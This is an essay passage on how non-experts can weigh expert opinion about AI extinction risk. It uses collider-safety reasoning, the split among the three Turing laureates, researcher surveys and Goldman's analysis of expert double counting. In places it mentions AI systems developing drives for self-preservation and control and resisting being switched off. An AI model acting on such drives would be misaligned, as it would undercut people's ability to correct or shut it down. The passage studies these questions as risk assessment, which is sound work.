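Ord and colleagues offer a way to discount an expert's assurance without finding the mistake in it. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the safety argument being sound. If the catastrophe happens, the argument is either sound or flawed, so the total probability is the sum of the two cases:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things are both true equals the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this rule to each case gives

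P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where the upright bar means "given". A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the risk if its own argument is sound.

In their illustration, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001.

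The resulting probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Serious errors also occur when the stakes are high. In 1954 a hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight because its American designers had left the reactions of one form of lithium out of their model. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

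The risk *if* the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and the total risk depends heavily on it. If the reader in the example lowers it from one in a thousand to one in a million, the total falls to about two in a billion, only twice the report's figure. Ord and colleagues admitted that people have very little idea what this risk should be for the collider. They thought it would be too bold to put it below 0.15 per cent without a substantial argument, and concluded that the existing safety report should not settle the question.

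That conclusion is reasonable, but a mistake in a proof of safety is not itself a reason to expect disaster. Most ways of being wrong about black holes would not put the Earth in danger. Independent arguments also help, because a flaw in one need not affect the others. If Hawking was wrong about evaporation, for instance, the survival of white dwarfs would still be evidence that black holes made in a collider are harmless.

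Ord and colleagues argue that the formula would not forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own method. Even if there is only a 10 per cent chance that the method is right, the risk in their example is about one in ten million, still a hundred times what the report claimed.

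Allowing for a flawed argument matters most when experts call a risk tiny. If a report puts the risk at 10 per cent, the correction might change the figure only to 10.001 per cent. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the objection that people could justify banning almost anything by imagining a terrible enough disaster, however improbable. It replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are "very far from tiny". The paper acknowledges that these figures are imprecise and contested, but holds that people must work with them when doing nothing is also a choice.

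### What the Earth's survival shows

Shortly before the planned start, Ellis told colleagues that getting the collider working would end the argument, and that within weeks everyone would know the safety group had been right. Johnson points out that a successful start could not show this, because a black hole might grow unnoticed for years. An electrical fault wrecked part of the machine before any collisions took place. CERN then began at half the designed energy, close to the gradual approach Plaga had wanted, though for a different reason.

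The collider has been running since 2010 and has reached 13.6 trillion electronvolts, just short of the 14 trillion it was designed for. The Earth's survival counts most against Rössler's five-year scenario, although a stubborn defender could say that the collider has never reached full energy. It counts very little against Plaga, because the Earth would almost certainly have survived even if he was right about a small residual risk.

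In a hypothetical case, if a critic had given the Earth a 50 per cent chance of surviving until now, survival would be about twice as probable on CERN's view as on the critic's. If the critic had instead put the risk at one in a million, survival would be only about 1.000001 times as probable on CERN's view. So a novice can't use the safe run to judge whether one in a million or one in a billion was the better estimate before the machine started.

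The collider's safe operation also doesn't show that everyone who called it safe had reasoned well, just as a drunk driver's getting home doesn't show that the drive was safe. Kent's corrections were right regardless of what happened at RHIC, and the simple cosmic-ray argument had a real gap even though no black hole ever caused harm. The stronger evidence for CERN's position came from billions of years of cosmic rays and existed before the first collision, and the collider's own record adds little to it.

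Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noted in 2005 that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. By then, RHIC had been running for five years on a safety case that overlooked this. Their corrected estimate still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. Evidence from distant white dwarfs partly avoids the problem, because astronomers would still be here to notice if black holes had destroyed them.

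## Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who have equal credentials and disagree

The physicists with the best credentials agreed that the collider was safe, but the most decorated AI researchers disagree about whether AI is safe. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting huge numbers of internal settings. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could endanger humanity, but LeCun dismisses the danger.

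### Three careers and two opinions

A 2023 forum post, *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, describes how their careers overlap. In the 1980s Hinton helped to popularise backpropagation, a method for working out how to change a neural network's settings after it makes a mistake. LeCun joined Hinton's research group after finishing his doctorate in 1987, then moved to Bell Labs, where Bengio helped him build a system that read handwritten cheques. Hinton co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition program that began the current AI boom. Bengio's work on translation helped lead to the design used in today's language models.

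Hinton left Google in May 2023 and began to warn the public about AI. In 2024 he and Bengio published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the journal *Science*, with 23 other authors. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, says LeCun considers the probability of an AI catastrophe "effectively zero", but the reference list gives the 2023 post cited for this as "P(doom) < 1%". The difference matters because a 0.9 per cent chance of extinction is below 1 per cent but would mean 72 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion.

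Hinton's estimate varies too. He usually gives 10 to 20 per cent, but *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the companion site to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts his "independent personal assessment" above 50 per cent. Both figures could be honest if the higher one is what Hinton thinks before he allows for colleagues who disagree with him. In that case, a novice who averaged his 10 to 20 per cent with LeCun's figure would be counting LeCun's opinion twice.

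### What a two-to-one majority is worth

All three rank at the top of Anderson's ladder for research on neural networks. Hinton also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, but that was for work on neural networks too, so it adds little to the Turing Award as evidence of his ability to judge danger.

The novice could still count how many laureates take each side. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 60 per cent chance of being right about whether the danger is serious, and that each made up his mind separately. If the danger is serious, the chance that Hinton and Bengio would say so and LeCun would deny it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it isn't, the chance of the same split is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096. The likelihood ratio is 0.144 / 0.096 = 1.5, which would move a novice from 50 per cent to 60 per cent. Hearing Hinton alone would have had the same effect, because LeCun's view cancels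 out Bengio's.

The novice doesn't have the 60 per cent figure. If prizewinners were no more accurate than a coin toss on this question, the ratio would be 1 and the majority view would not be evidence for either side.

If Anyone Builds It treats the split as evidence that AI is an immature field, because experts in a mature one don't disagree this much about how a machine works. AI companies can make their systems more powerful without understanding how they work, which the site compares to growing bombs. Physicists, by contrast, couldn't have built an atomic bomb while they were still arguing about the basic properties of matter. This difference is a good reason not to find the disagreement comforting, even though immaturity is usually reassuring. But the field's immaturity also weakens the warnings, since people in it may be as wrong about danger as about safety. The site advises readers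 to evaluate the arguments, which a novice can't do.

### What the prize was for

Building neural networks takes different skills from forecasting technology, and both differ from working out how companies, armies and governments will use powerful systems. Levy similarly argues about the pandemic that someone who knows how viruses evolve typically can't say whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs.

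The laureates have one impressive success as forecasters. When they started, most AI researchers were trying to program reasoning with explicit symbols and rules. The three chose neural networks and kept working on them from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, when there was little progress. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* gives them credit for this, but notes that they chose neural networks because the brain seemed to work that way, which is probably not why the networks succeeded. It adds that they, like almost everyone else, failed to foresee how quickly AI would advance in the years before 2023. The post concludes that the three deserve more weight than most other sources on AI risk, but that any single expert deserves less weight here than in most fields.

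One reader objected that the brain was worth copying *because* it was so capable, so the laureates' reasoning was sounder than the post suggested. The author replied that Hinton had kept looking for learning methods closer to the brain's. According to the reply, Hinton said in 2023 that he became worried about superintelligence while working on one of these methods, when he realised that backpropagation would be better than any method inspired by the brain.

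If that is how Hinton came to worry, his expertise supports part of his case, because few people are better qualified to compare backpropagation with its alternatives. But whether a superior learning method would lead to human extinction also depends on what goals such systems would have and how much power people would give them. His prize is much weaker evidence that he is right about those questions.

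### Experts outside their field

Philosophers who discuss this problem draw on *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne 2018), which argues that trespassers, experts who judge questions outside their field, lack the other field's evidence, the skill to interpret it, or both. Ballantyne's main example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found that it didn't work as he claimed. Pauling accused them of fraud, and vitamin manufacturers paid for his campaign.

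Pauling had clearly left chemistry, but trespassing is harder to spot on what Ballantyne calls a hybridized question, which needs evidence or skills from at least two fields. To explain the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, for example, researchers draw on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI could cause human extinction is also a hybridized question, so almost anyone who answers it confidently is trespassing on a field outside their own.

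Ballantyne argues that experts who realise this have a reason to be less confident, unless they can defend themselves in one of three ways:

1. They may have good reason to think that the other field has no relevant evidence or skills, as most scientists think of astrology.
2. Their own field's evidence may settle the question conclusively.
3. Their skills may transfer to the other field.

He thinks trespassers can rarely rely on any of these. Someone has to know a field to show that it has nothing to offer, so LeCun couldn't dismiss AI safety research just because he hadn't found it useful. The second defence is hard to believe while informed people are still arguing, and this counts against all three laureates.

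The third defence is probably the most tempting for a famous scientist, and Ballantyne uses psychology to assess it. In one experiment, boys shot at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit the target after the experimenters changed its depth. But skills often fail to transfer even between closely related problems. In another experiment, people solved a puzzle about medicine and then failed to solve one about warfare that had the same underlying structure. Skills are generally less likely to transfer the more the new setting differs from the old one. By this standard, the laureates' skills should help them judge how the next neural network will behave, but much less how governments will respond to it.

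Levy and Varley write in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise. They add that a trespasser also needs to know whom to defer to and when to be cautious about dissenting, which people learn only through long experience in a field. An outsider may read the right papers and still not know which objections the specialists have already rejected.

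Ballantyne recommends that trespassers work with experts from the other fields. Hinton and Bengio did this to some extent in *Science*, where their co-authors included the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. A novice can easily check a list of authors, but Ballantyne concedes in a footnote that trespassers may not be able to tell whether their collaborators are representative of their field. Historians who thought the warning was absurd would also have been unlikely to sign it.

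### What experts owe their listeners

Ballantyne's principle concerns trespassers who know they are outside their field. Joshua DiPaolo, in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021), wants an account that also covers those who don't know, and that explains why the trespasser's expertise matters. Appealing to trespassing's effect on novices would help meet both conditions. A laureate's opinion about extinction gets attention because of the prize, whether or not he realizes he is outside his field. If people listen to him because of the prize, he owes them a clear account of which parts of his opinion rest on the work that won it.

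Hinton partly did this when he called his own estimate a wild guess. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that such a disclaimer wouldn't be enough in court, because witnesses called as experts can't avoid trespassing just by adding that they aren't speaking as experts. It also argues that judges and jurors can often recognise a trespasser from credentials and track record. This works if the court knows which credentials the question calls for, as it would if a chemist testified about cancer treatment, but nobody has agreed which credentials are needed to judge the risk of extinction by AI.

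Trespassing is also harder to spot when experts don't explain their reasoning. Boyd (2023), in *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse*, complains that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of catastrophe soon after human-level AI at about 50/50 without saying how he reached the number. Christiano has written about his reasons elsewhere, but a reader who sees only the number can't easily distinguish it from a remark by James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, who said he had warned everyone about AI in 1984.

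Prestige clearly sways some people. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* mentions a friend who had rejected the arguments about AI risk until Hinton spoke out. But Kahan's experiment with the credentials of climate authors suggests that a prize may persuade mainly those who already like the conclusion. In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, Ballantyne and Dunning (2018) report that people who understood scientific method well trusted scientific conclusions more, while those who knew least about it were the most dismissive. That finding concerns trust in science generally, so it doesn't show whether readers notice when a prizewinner is speaking outside their field.

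### Do worried researchers know more?

If many AI researchers have never studied the arguments about danger, a novice might give more weight to those who have. Field's survey is evidence about how many have studied them. Field e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses (about 10 per cent). About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers.

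The survey asked how well people knew certain AI safety terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that intelligent systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21 per cent knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it.) People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The survey also covered "scalable oversight", which means ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people. Among those familiar with that term, 15 per cent thought humans could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of those who weren't.

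Field suggests that some researchers are sceptical because they don't know the literature. But concern could equally lead people to the literature, since researchers who see AI as an ordinary tool have little reason to read about AI self-preservation. Knowing a literature well also doesn't show that its claims are true, as astrologers probably know the most about astrology.

The survey included an experiment that might have helped separate these explanations. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a *Wired* article that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. This is only weak evidence against the idea that knowledge produces concern, because a few minutes' reading can't teach someone a field and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey.

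The link between familiarity and concern was also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers (0.23 squared is roughly 0.05). Knowing the term is also not the same as knowing the idea, since most respondents were unfamiliar with the term, yet 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

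Field's most quoted result is that 78 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77 per cent in the body of the paper). But 43 per cent said that such risks are generally overstated. The two figures add up to at least 120 per cent, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, but the 78 per cent therefore includes many people who think the risks are overstated.

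The sample can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Nine in ten of those invited didn't reply, and interest in the subject may have affected who did. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study, so their answers may reflect one community's outlook. Unfamiliarity also can't explain the disagreement among the laureates. LeCun argued about instrumental convergence with Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell on Facebook in 2019, so he knows the idea and rejects the conclusion they draw from it.

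### Who decides who the experts are

Some safety researchers would say that novices should not consult the laureates. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists "wrong experts" among the sources of scepticism about AI risk. He compares AI developers who comment on safety to a cement specialist who advises on where to put a building's emergency exits. But all three men won the Turing Award for building AI, so this objection applies to Hinton's warnings as much as to LeCun's dismissals. Bengio has since moved his research into AI safety, which gives him a better claim to expertise there, but only for people who already accept that the field is sound.

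Sceptics can reply that if only safety researchers count as experts on safety, agreement among them is unsurprising, because people who think the danger is imaginary seldom study it for a living. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the Noahpinion blog, uses "squatting" for groups with "little claim to expertise beyond a mutual agreement to represent each other as experts". It applies the idea to fields such as literature and religion and describes even string theory as vulnerable, but critics could say the same of AI safety. Field's survey gives these critics some support, because the safety researchers in it knew slightly less about standard machine learning than the other respondents did.

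Whether an outsider can test this charge depends on what kind of field AI safety is. Nguyen (2020), in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a "cognitive island" if only experts can recognise other experts in it. Outsiders have no test of their own for expertise in such a field, and it has no links to another field where they do. Aircraft engineering isn't an island, because anyone can see that planes rarely crash. Outsiders can't judge particle physics directly, but it isn't an island either, because nuclear engineers depend on it and outsiders can see that reactors work. Nguyen thinks that morality and art criticism may be islands. He also describes "cognitive swamps", such as high finance before the mortgage crash, where tests and links exist but are so obscure that the field is almost as hard for outsiders to assess as an island.

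Parts of AI safety are linked to things a novice can check. Christiano and other safety researchers helped develop a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Companies now use the method to make chatbots more helpful, and anyone can try these chatbots. This gives a novice some reason to trust Christiano about how to train AI systems, but almost none to trust his 50/50 estimate of catastrophe, because the method would work just as well if that estimate were far too high. AI safety as a whole therefore looks more like a swamp than an island, but its forecasts of extinction come close to meeting both of Nguyen's conditions.

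Nguyen argues that no credential can settle a dispute on an island, because people who disagree about the subject will also disagree about who deserves the credential. A partial expert can still make progress. A machine-learning researcher might notice that a colleague in AI safety keeps raising points that she had missed and finds convincing on reflection. This gives her grounds to think the colleague understands the subject better than she does. But she relies on her own judgment to recognise a good point, and if that judgment is badly wrong, she will choose advisers who share her mistakes and become more confident as they agree with her.

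Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can trap honest, careful people. Someone who starts out thinking of AI as a tool will probably find LeCun more sensible than Hinton, and will then trust the researchers LeCun respects. Someone who starts out thinking of AI as a new species will make the opposite choice, and both will be following a Turing Award winner.

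## Counting experts through statements, surveys and a joint report

Three laureates are too few to show what a whole field thinks. For a larger count, a novice can look at who has signed public warnings, how AI researchers answer surveys, or a report that sets out where experts disagree. All three sources include people who worry about human extinction. The value of the count depends on how many of those people reached their opinion separately, which is harder to tell.

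### Signatures

In May 2023 a group that included Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1 per cent could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 50. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* groups experts with different views under one warning. Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects percentages and expects everyone to die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods.

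A list of signatures also leaves out everyone who declined. A warning signed by 300 professors is impressive if the organisers wrote to 400, but much less so if 40,000 others saw it and ignored it. The Oregon Petition collected tens of thousands of signatures against the climate consensus, even though nearly all climatologists accepted that consensus. Signatures can disprove the claim that no serious researcher is worried, but Bengio's signature alone is enough to do so.

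More warnings followed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that his post prompted others at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to speak up. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent as echoing Coxon's concerns, and both men had worked for the same company.

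The nonprofit Palisade Research then published interviews with 12 current and former employees of the big AI laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that the interviewees are not a representative sample, because it approached people through its own contacts and those who agreed to talk mostly had something to say.

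### Surveys

The research group AI Impacts avoids some of these problems by writing to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the results of the October 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) explains. Both surveys asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

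| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers counted | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median probability of extinction or similar | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 | 2098 |

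The median, or middle answer, doubled between the two surveys, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. If many people answer in round numbers, a small change of opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. A novice who thinks every respondent is equally likely to have the right probability should also use the mean, because the novice's own probability should then be the average of theirs. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers, and we can't tell from the survey whether that minority knows more than the rest or is just more alarmed.

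The answers also vary widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Hanania gives the quartiles for the 2024 survey as 1, 10 and 25 per cent, so about a quarter of the researchers gave 1 per cent or less and about a quarter gave 25 per cent or more. Hanania's conclusion that the field can't agree on anything is truer of the probability than of what to do about it, since 72 per cent of respondents wanted more research on AI safety. But when AI Impacts asked what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, they split almost evenly, with 34 per cent choosing a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one.

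The wording of a question can matter as much as the respondent's opinion. Researchers surveyed in 2023 predicted that machines would be able to do every job 69 years after they could do every task better than people, though machines that could do every task better could presumably do every job too. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates are so far apart. They also asked about the tasks in two ways. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

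AI Impacts used three versions of the extinction question. The general one had no time limit and covered any way in which AI might cause the disaster. Another covered only disasters that happen because humans can't control AI, and the third covered only the next 100 years. In 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent for the general version and 10 per cent for one of the narrower ones. A layperson can see that these answers are inconsistent, because a disaster can't be more likely to happen in one particular way, or by a particular date, than to happen at all. Different people answered each version, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the inconsistency suggests that the difference between 5 and 10 per cent means little.

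Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, discusses a much larger effect in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Ezra Karger and colleagues told people the odds of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than usual. Grace replies that she knows of only one study that has found this, and that a researcher who meant one in a million would be more likely to type 0 or 1 per cent than 5.

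An open question gives different results. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, since a person can think extinction has a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about fake news. A vaguer question makes agreement easier. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll by the website Cybernews, in which 30 per cent of 103 researchers thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Some of them may have meant a 2 per cent chance of disaster and others a 60 per cent chance.

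### The people who didn't answer

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. The suspicion is fair, because the response rate was 15 per cent and worried researchers might have been keener to take part. Grace answers that the invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts paid respondents $50 each, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey.

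Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impact of machines smarter than humans. They gave a median of 5 per cent, the same as everyone else, so committed campaigners can't have produced that figure. But people who have barely thought about a subject have little expertise in it, and their 5 per cent could be either a considered judgment or a way of saying they don't know.

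Other gaps in the sample skew the results in different directions. Women took part less often than men and expected less extreme outcomes. People with a first degree from Asia also took part less often, but they gave higher estimates of risk. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey.

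Even a perfect sample would include only people who build AI. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack skill in forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that people have long tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future. The 2024 respondents' date of 2042, 18 years away, falls within that range. The paper leaves open whether the surveys' earlier dates reflect new evidence or the same habit.

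Respondents may also not have been thinking of extinction. Grace admits that the question combines it with other permanent disasters, and that some respondents mentioned other risks in their comments. The survey therefore can't confirm Hubinger's estimate, which was for extinction alone and within ten years.

### A report that records disagreement

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chairs, takes a different approach from a petition or a poll. On whether AI could greatly speed up AI research, for example, it says that experts disagree and gives figures from a pilot study of AI forecasting experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually accurate records. The study asked how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert said 20 per cent,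 and the median superforecaster said 8 per cent. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18 per cent in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

The joint report is more useful to a novice than a single average because it shows who disagrees with whom and names an event that would change some of their minds. A novice can watch for AI systems that beat researchers on month-long projects without knowing how the systems work. But someone has to choose which disagreements to include and whose numbers to print. Bengio also signed the 2023 statement, so a novice who treats the statement and the report as separate sources of concern is partly counting him twice.

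### Why a follower adds nothing

Goldman explains what is wrong with double counting by imagining a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. However reliable the guru is, a novice who has heard him learns nothing more from the followers, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong.

Goldman proves this with likelihood ratios. Let H be the claim that the danger is serious, and let X and Y mean that the first and second expert accept it. The likelihood ratio for the first expert's opinion is

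P(X | H) / P(X | not H).

For both opinions together it is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H).

By the multiplication rule that Ord and colleagues used for the collider, this equals

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The first bracket is the ratio for the first expert alone, so the second bracket contains everything the second expert adds. A blind follower is certain to agree with the first expert whether the claim is true or false, so the second bracket is 1 / 1 = 1 and the total doesn't change. Someone who agrees with the first expert 40 per cent of the time in each case also adds nothing, because 0.4 / 0.4 = 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

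Some invented numbers show how much this matters. A novice gives the claim a 10 per cent chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then hears from an expert who is twice as likely to accept the claim if it is true as if it is false. The odds become 2 to 9, or 18 per cent. What happens when a second expert agrees depends on how the two are connected:

- If the second expert is just as good and conditionally independent of the first, so that only the truth of the matter links their opinions, the odds double again to 4 to 9, or 31 per cent.
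- If the second expert follows the first, the novice stays at 18 per cent.
- If the second expert agrees with the first 80 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 60 per cent when it is false, the odds rise by a factor of 0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.33, which gives 23 per cent.

Ten independent experts of this modest quality would raise the novice's confidence in the claim from 10 per cent to 99 per cent, but one expert and nine followers would raise it only to 18 per cent. If a hundred people copy one expert who accepts the claim, and two equally good independent experts reject it, her confidence should fall from 10 per cent to about 5, even though most people accept it. Goldman similarly argues that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them.

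The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows of no connection between two experts may assume there is none. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field very often learn from the same third person even if they have never influenced each other.

An expert can still add evidence after listening to a colleague. Goldman's example is a second expert who hears the first one's reasons, thinks of objections the first had missed, and agrees only after answering them. The Delphi method is designed to encourage this. Experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasoning and revise. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a study in which 272 experts did this for three rounds, and judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe,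 so the result is little guide to the risk of extinction. The experts' final answers may be better than their first ones, but a novice shouldn't count them as 272 independent opinions.

### Coady's objection

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general. He says the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption and the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing. He accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but gives the practice a qualified defence.

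The proof relies on the strong assumption that the follower is equally likely to agree with the first expert whether the claim is true or false. That fits someone born into the guru's household, but most people who follow an expert chose that expert. If a follower chooses experts well, his choice gives the novice some evidence about the expert.

Another invented example shows the difference. The novice thinks a claim has a 10 per cent chance of being true, and that the first expert has a 50 per cent chance of being competent. A competent expert accepts true claims 80 per cent of the time and false ones 20 per cent of the time, while an incompetent one does no better than a coin toss. When she learns that the expert accepts the claim, her confidence in it rises to about 17 per cent. Her confidence in his competence falls to about 34 per cent, because he has accepted a claim she thought unlikely.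 Then she learns that a second person, who has never examined the claim, believes everything the first one says, and is four times as likely to follow a competent expert as an incompetent one. She should now be about 68 per cent confident that the first expert is competent, which raises the probability of his claim to 24 per cent.

Goldman's formula gives the same result, because in this example a true claim makes it more likely that the expert is competent and so has a follower. Goldman's principle fails only if "follower" includes people who chose their leader carefully. Even a thousand such followers could at most convince the novice that the expert is competent, which would raise the probability of his claim to only 31 per cent. People who follow him because he is famous, or because they like what he says, add no evidence. Coady's objection therefore gives a novice some reason to respect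 the followers of a well-chosen expert, but little reason to count them one by one.

Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people decide in turn and can see what earlier people chose. After a few have chosen the same thing, the next person may sensibly ignore her own evidence and copy them, and from then on observers learn nothing from each new choice. Agreement among many reasonable people can therefore rest on two or three early judgments.

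### Who depends on whom

Some of the people who warn about AI are closely connected. Coxon and Hubinger shared an employer, and colleagues see the same unreleased models and hear the same arguments. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes two people on how AI might cause a fatal epidemic: Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Thomas Larsen, who used to work there. Funding can also connect people. Most of the safety researchers who answered Field's survey came from the fellowship that funded it.

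Grace denies that AI Impacts shapes its surveys to please funders, saying that money for this work has been easy to find. That is a reasonable answer to a charge of dishonesty, but donors who already care about extinction may still be choosing to fund surveys that ask about it.

Sceptics also depend on one another. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay together, so their two names may represent one judgment. Researchers who build AI for a living also share a motive for thinking their work is safe, whoever employs them. But the sceptics Scripps News quotes seem less connected than Soares and Larsen. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that predictions of doom can't be proved or disproved. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that a virus designed by AI would work. Their reasons differ and come from different fields, so neither probably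 copied the other. Khlaaf was once a safety engineer at OpenAI, so people who have worked at an AI laboratory don't always share its employees' fears.

One post set off the other warnings of September 2026, so they look like a cascade. But people may have copied Coxon's decision to speak without copying his opinion. He wrote that executives and senior researchers sounded sensible in the press while expressing fear in private. If so, his post prompted people to reveal opinions they already held, and the number who came forward is some evidence. Researchers answered the AI Impacts survey 21 months before Coxon resigned, so his post can't have influenced their answers, though books, conferences and earlier open letters might have.

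*Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities* (Mayo-Wilson, 2013) uses a mathematical model to study rules such as believing what most experts seem to believe. The scientists in the model test different pills. Those who study the same pill can share their patients' results, but the others can only ask them whether it works. In the model, misunderstandings strongly affect how well such rules work, and so does whether specialists talk mostly to others in their field. An economist who asks an AI safety researcher about extinction is like a scientist asking about someone else's pill. But every specialist in the model eventually finds the right answer if he treats enough patients, and nobody can study extinction by collecting more cases of it.

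### Agreement between rivals

Agreement between people with opposed interests should count for more. In Goldman's formula, it makes the second bracket larger, because the second expert is less likely to go along with the first when the claim is false. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, and Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, agreed with him. Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı* reports that leading researchers in the industry also published a joint paper asking politicians to oversee AI systems that improve themselves.

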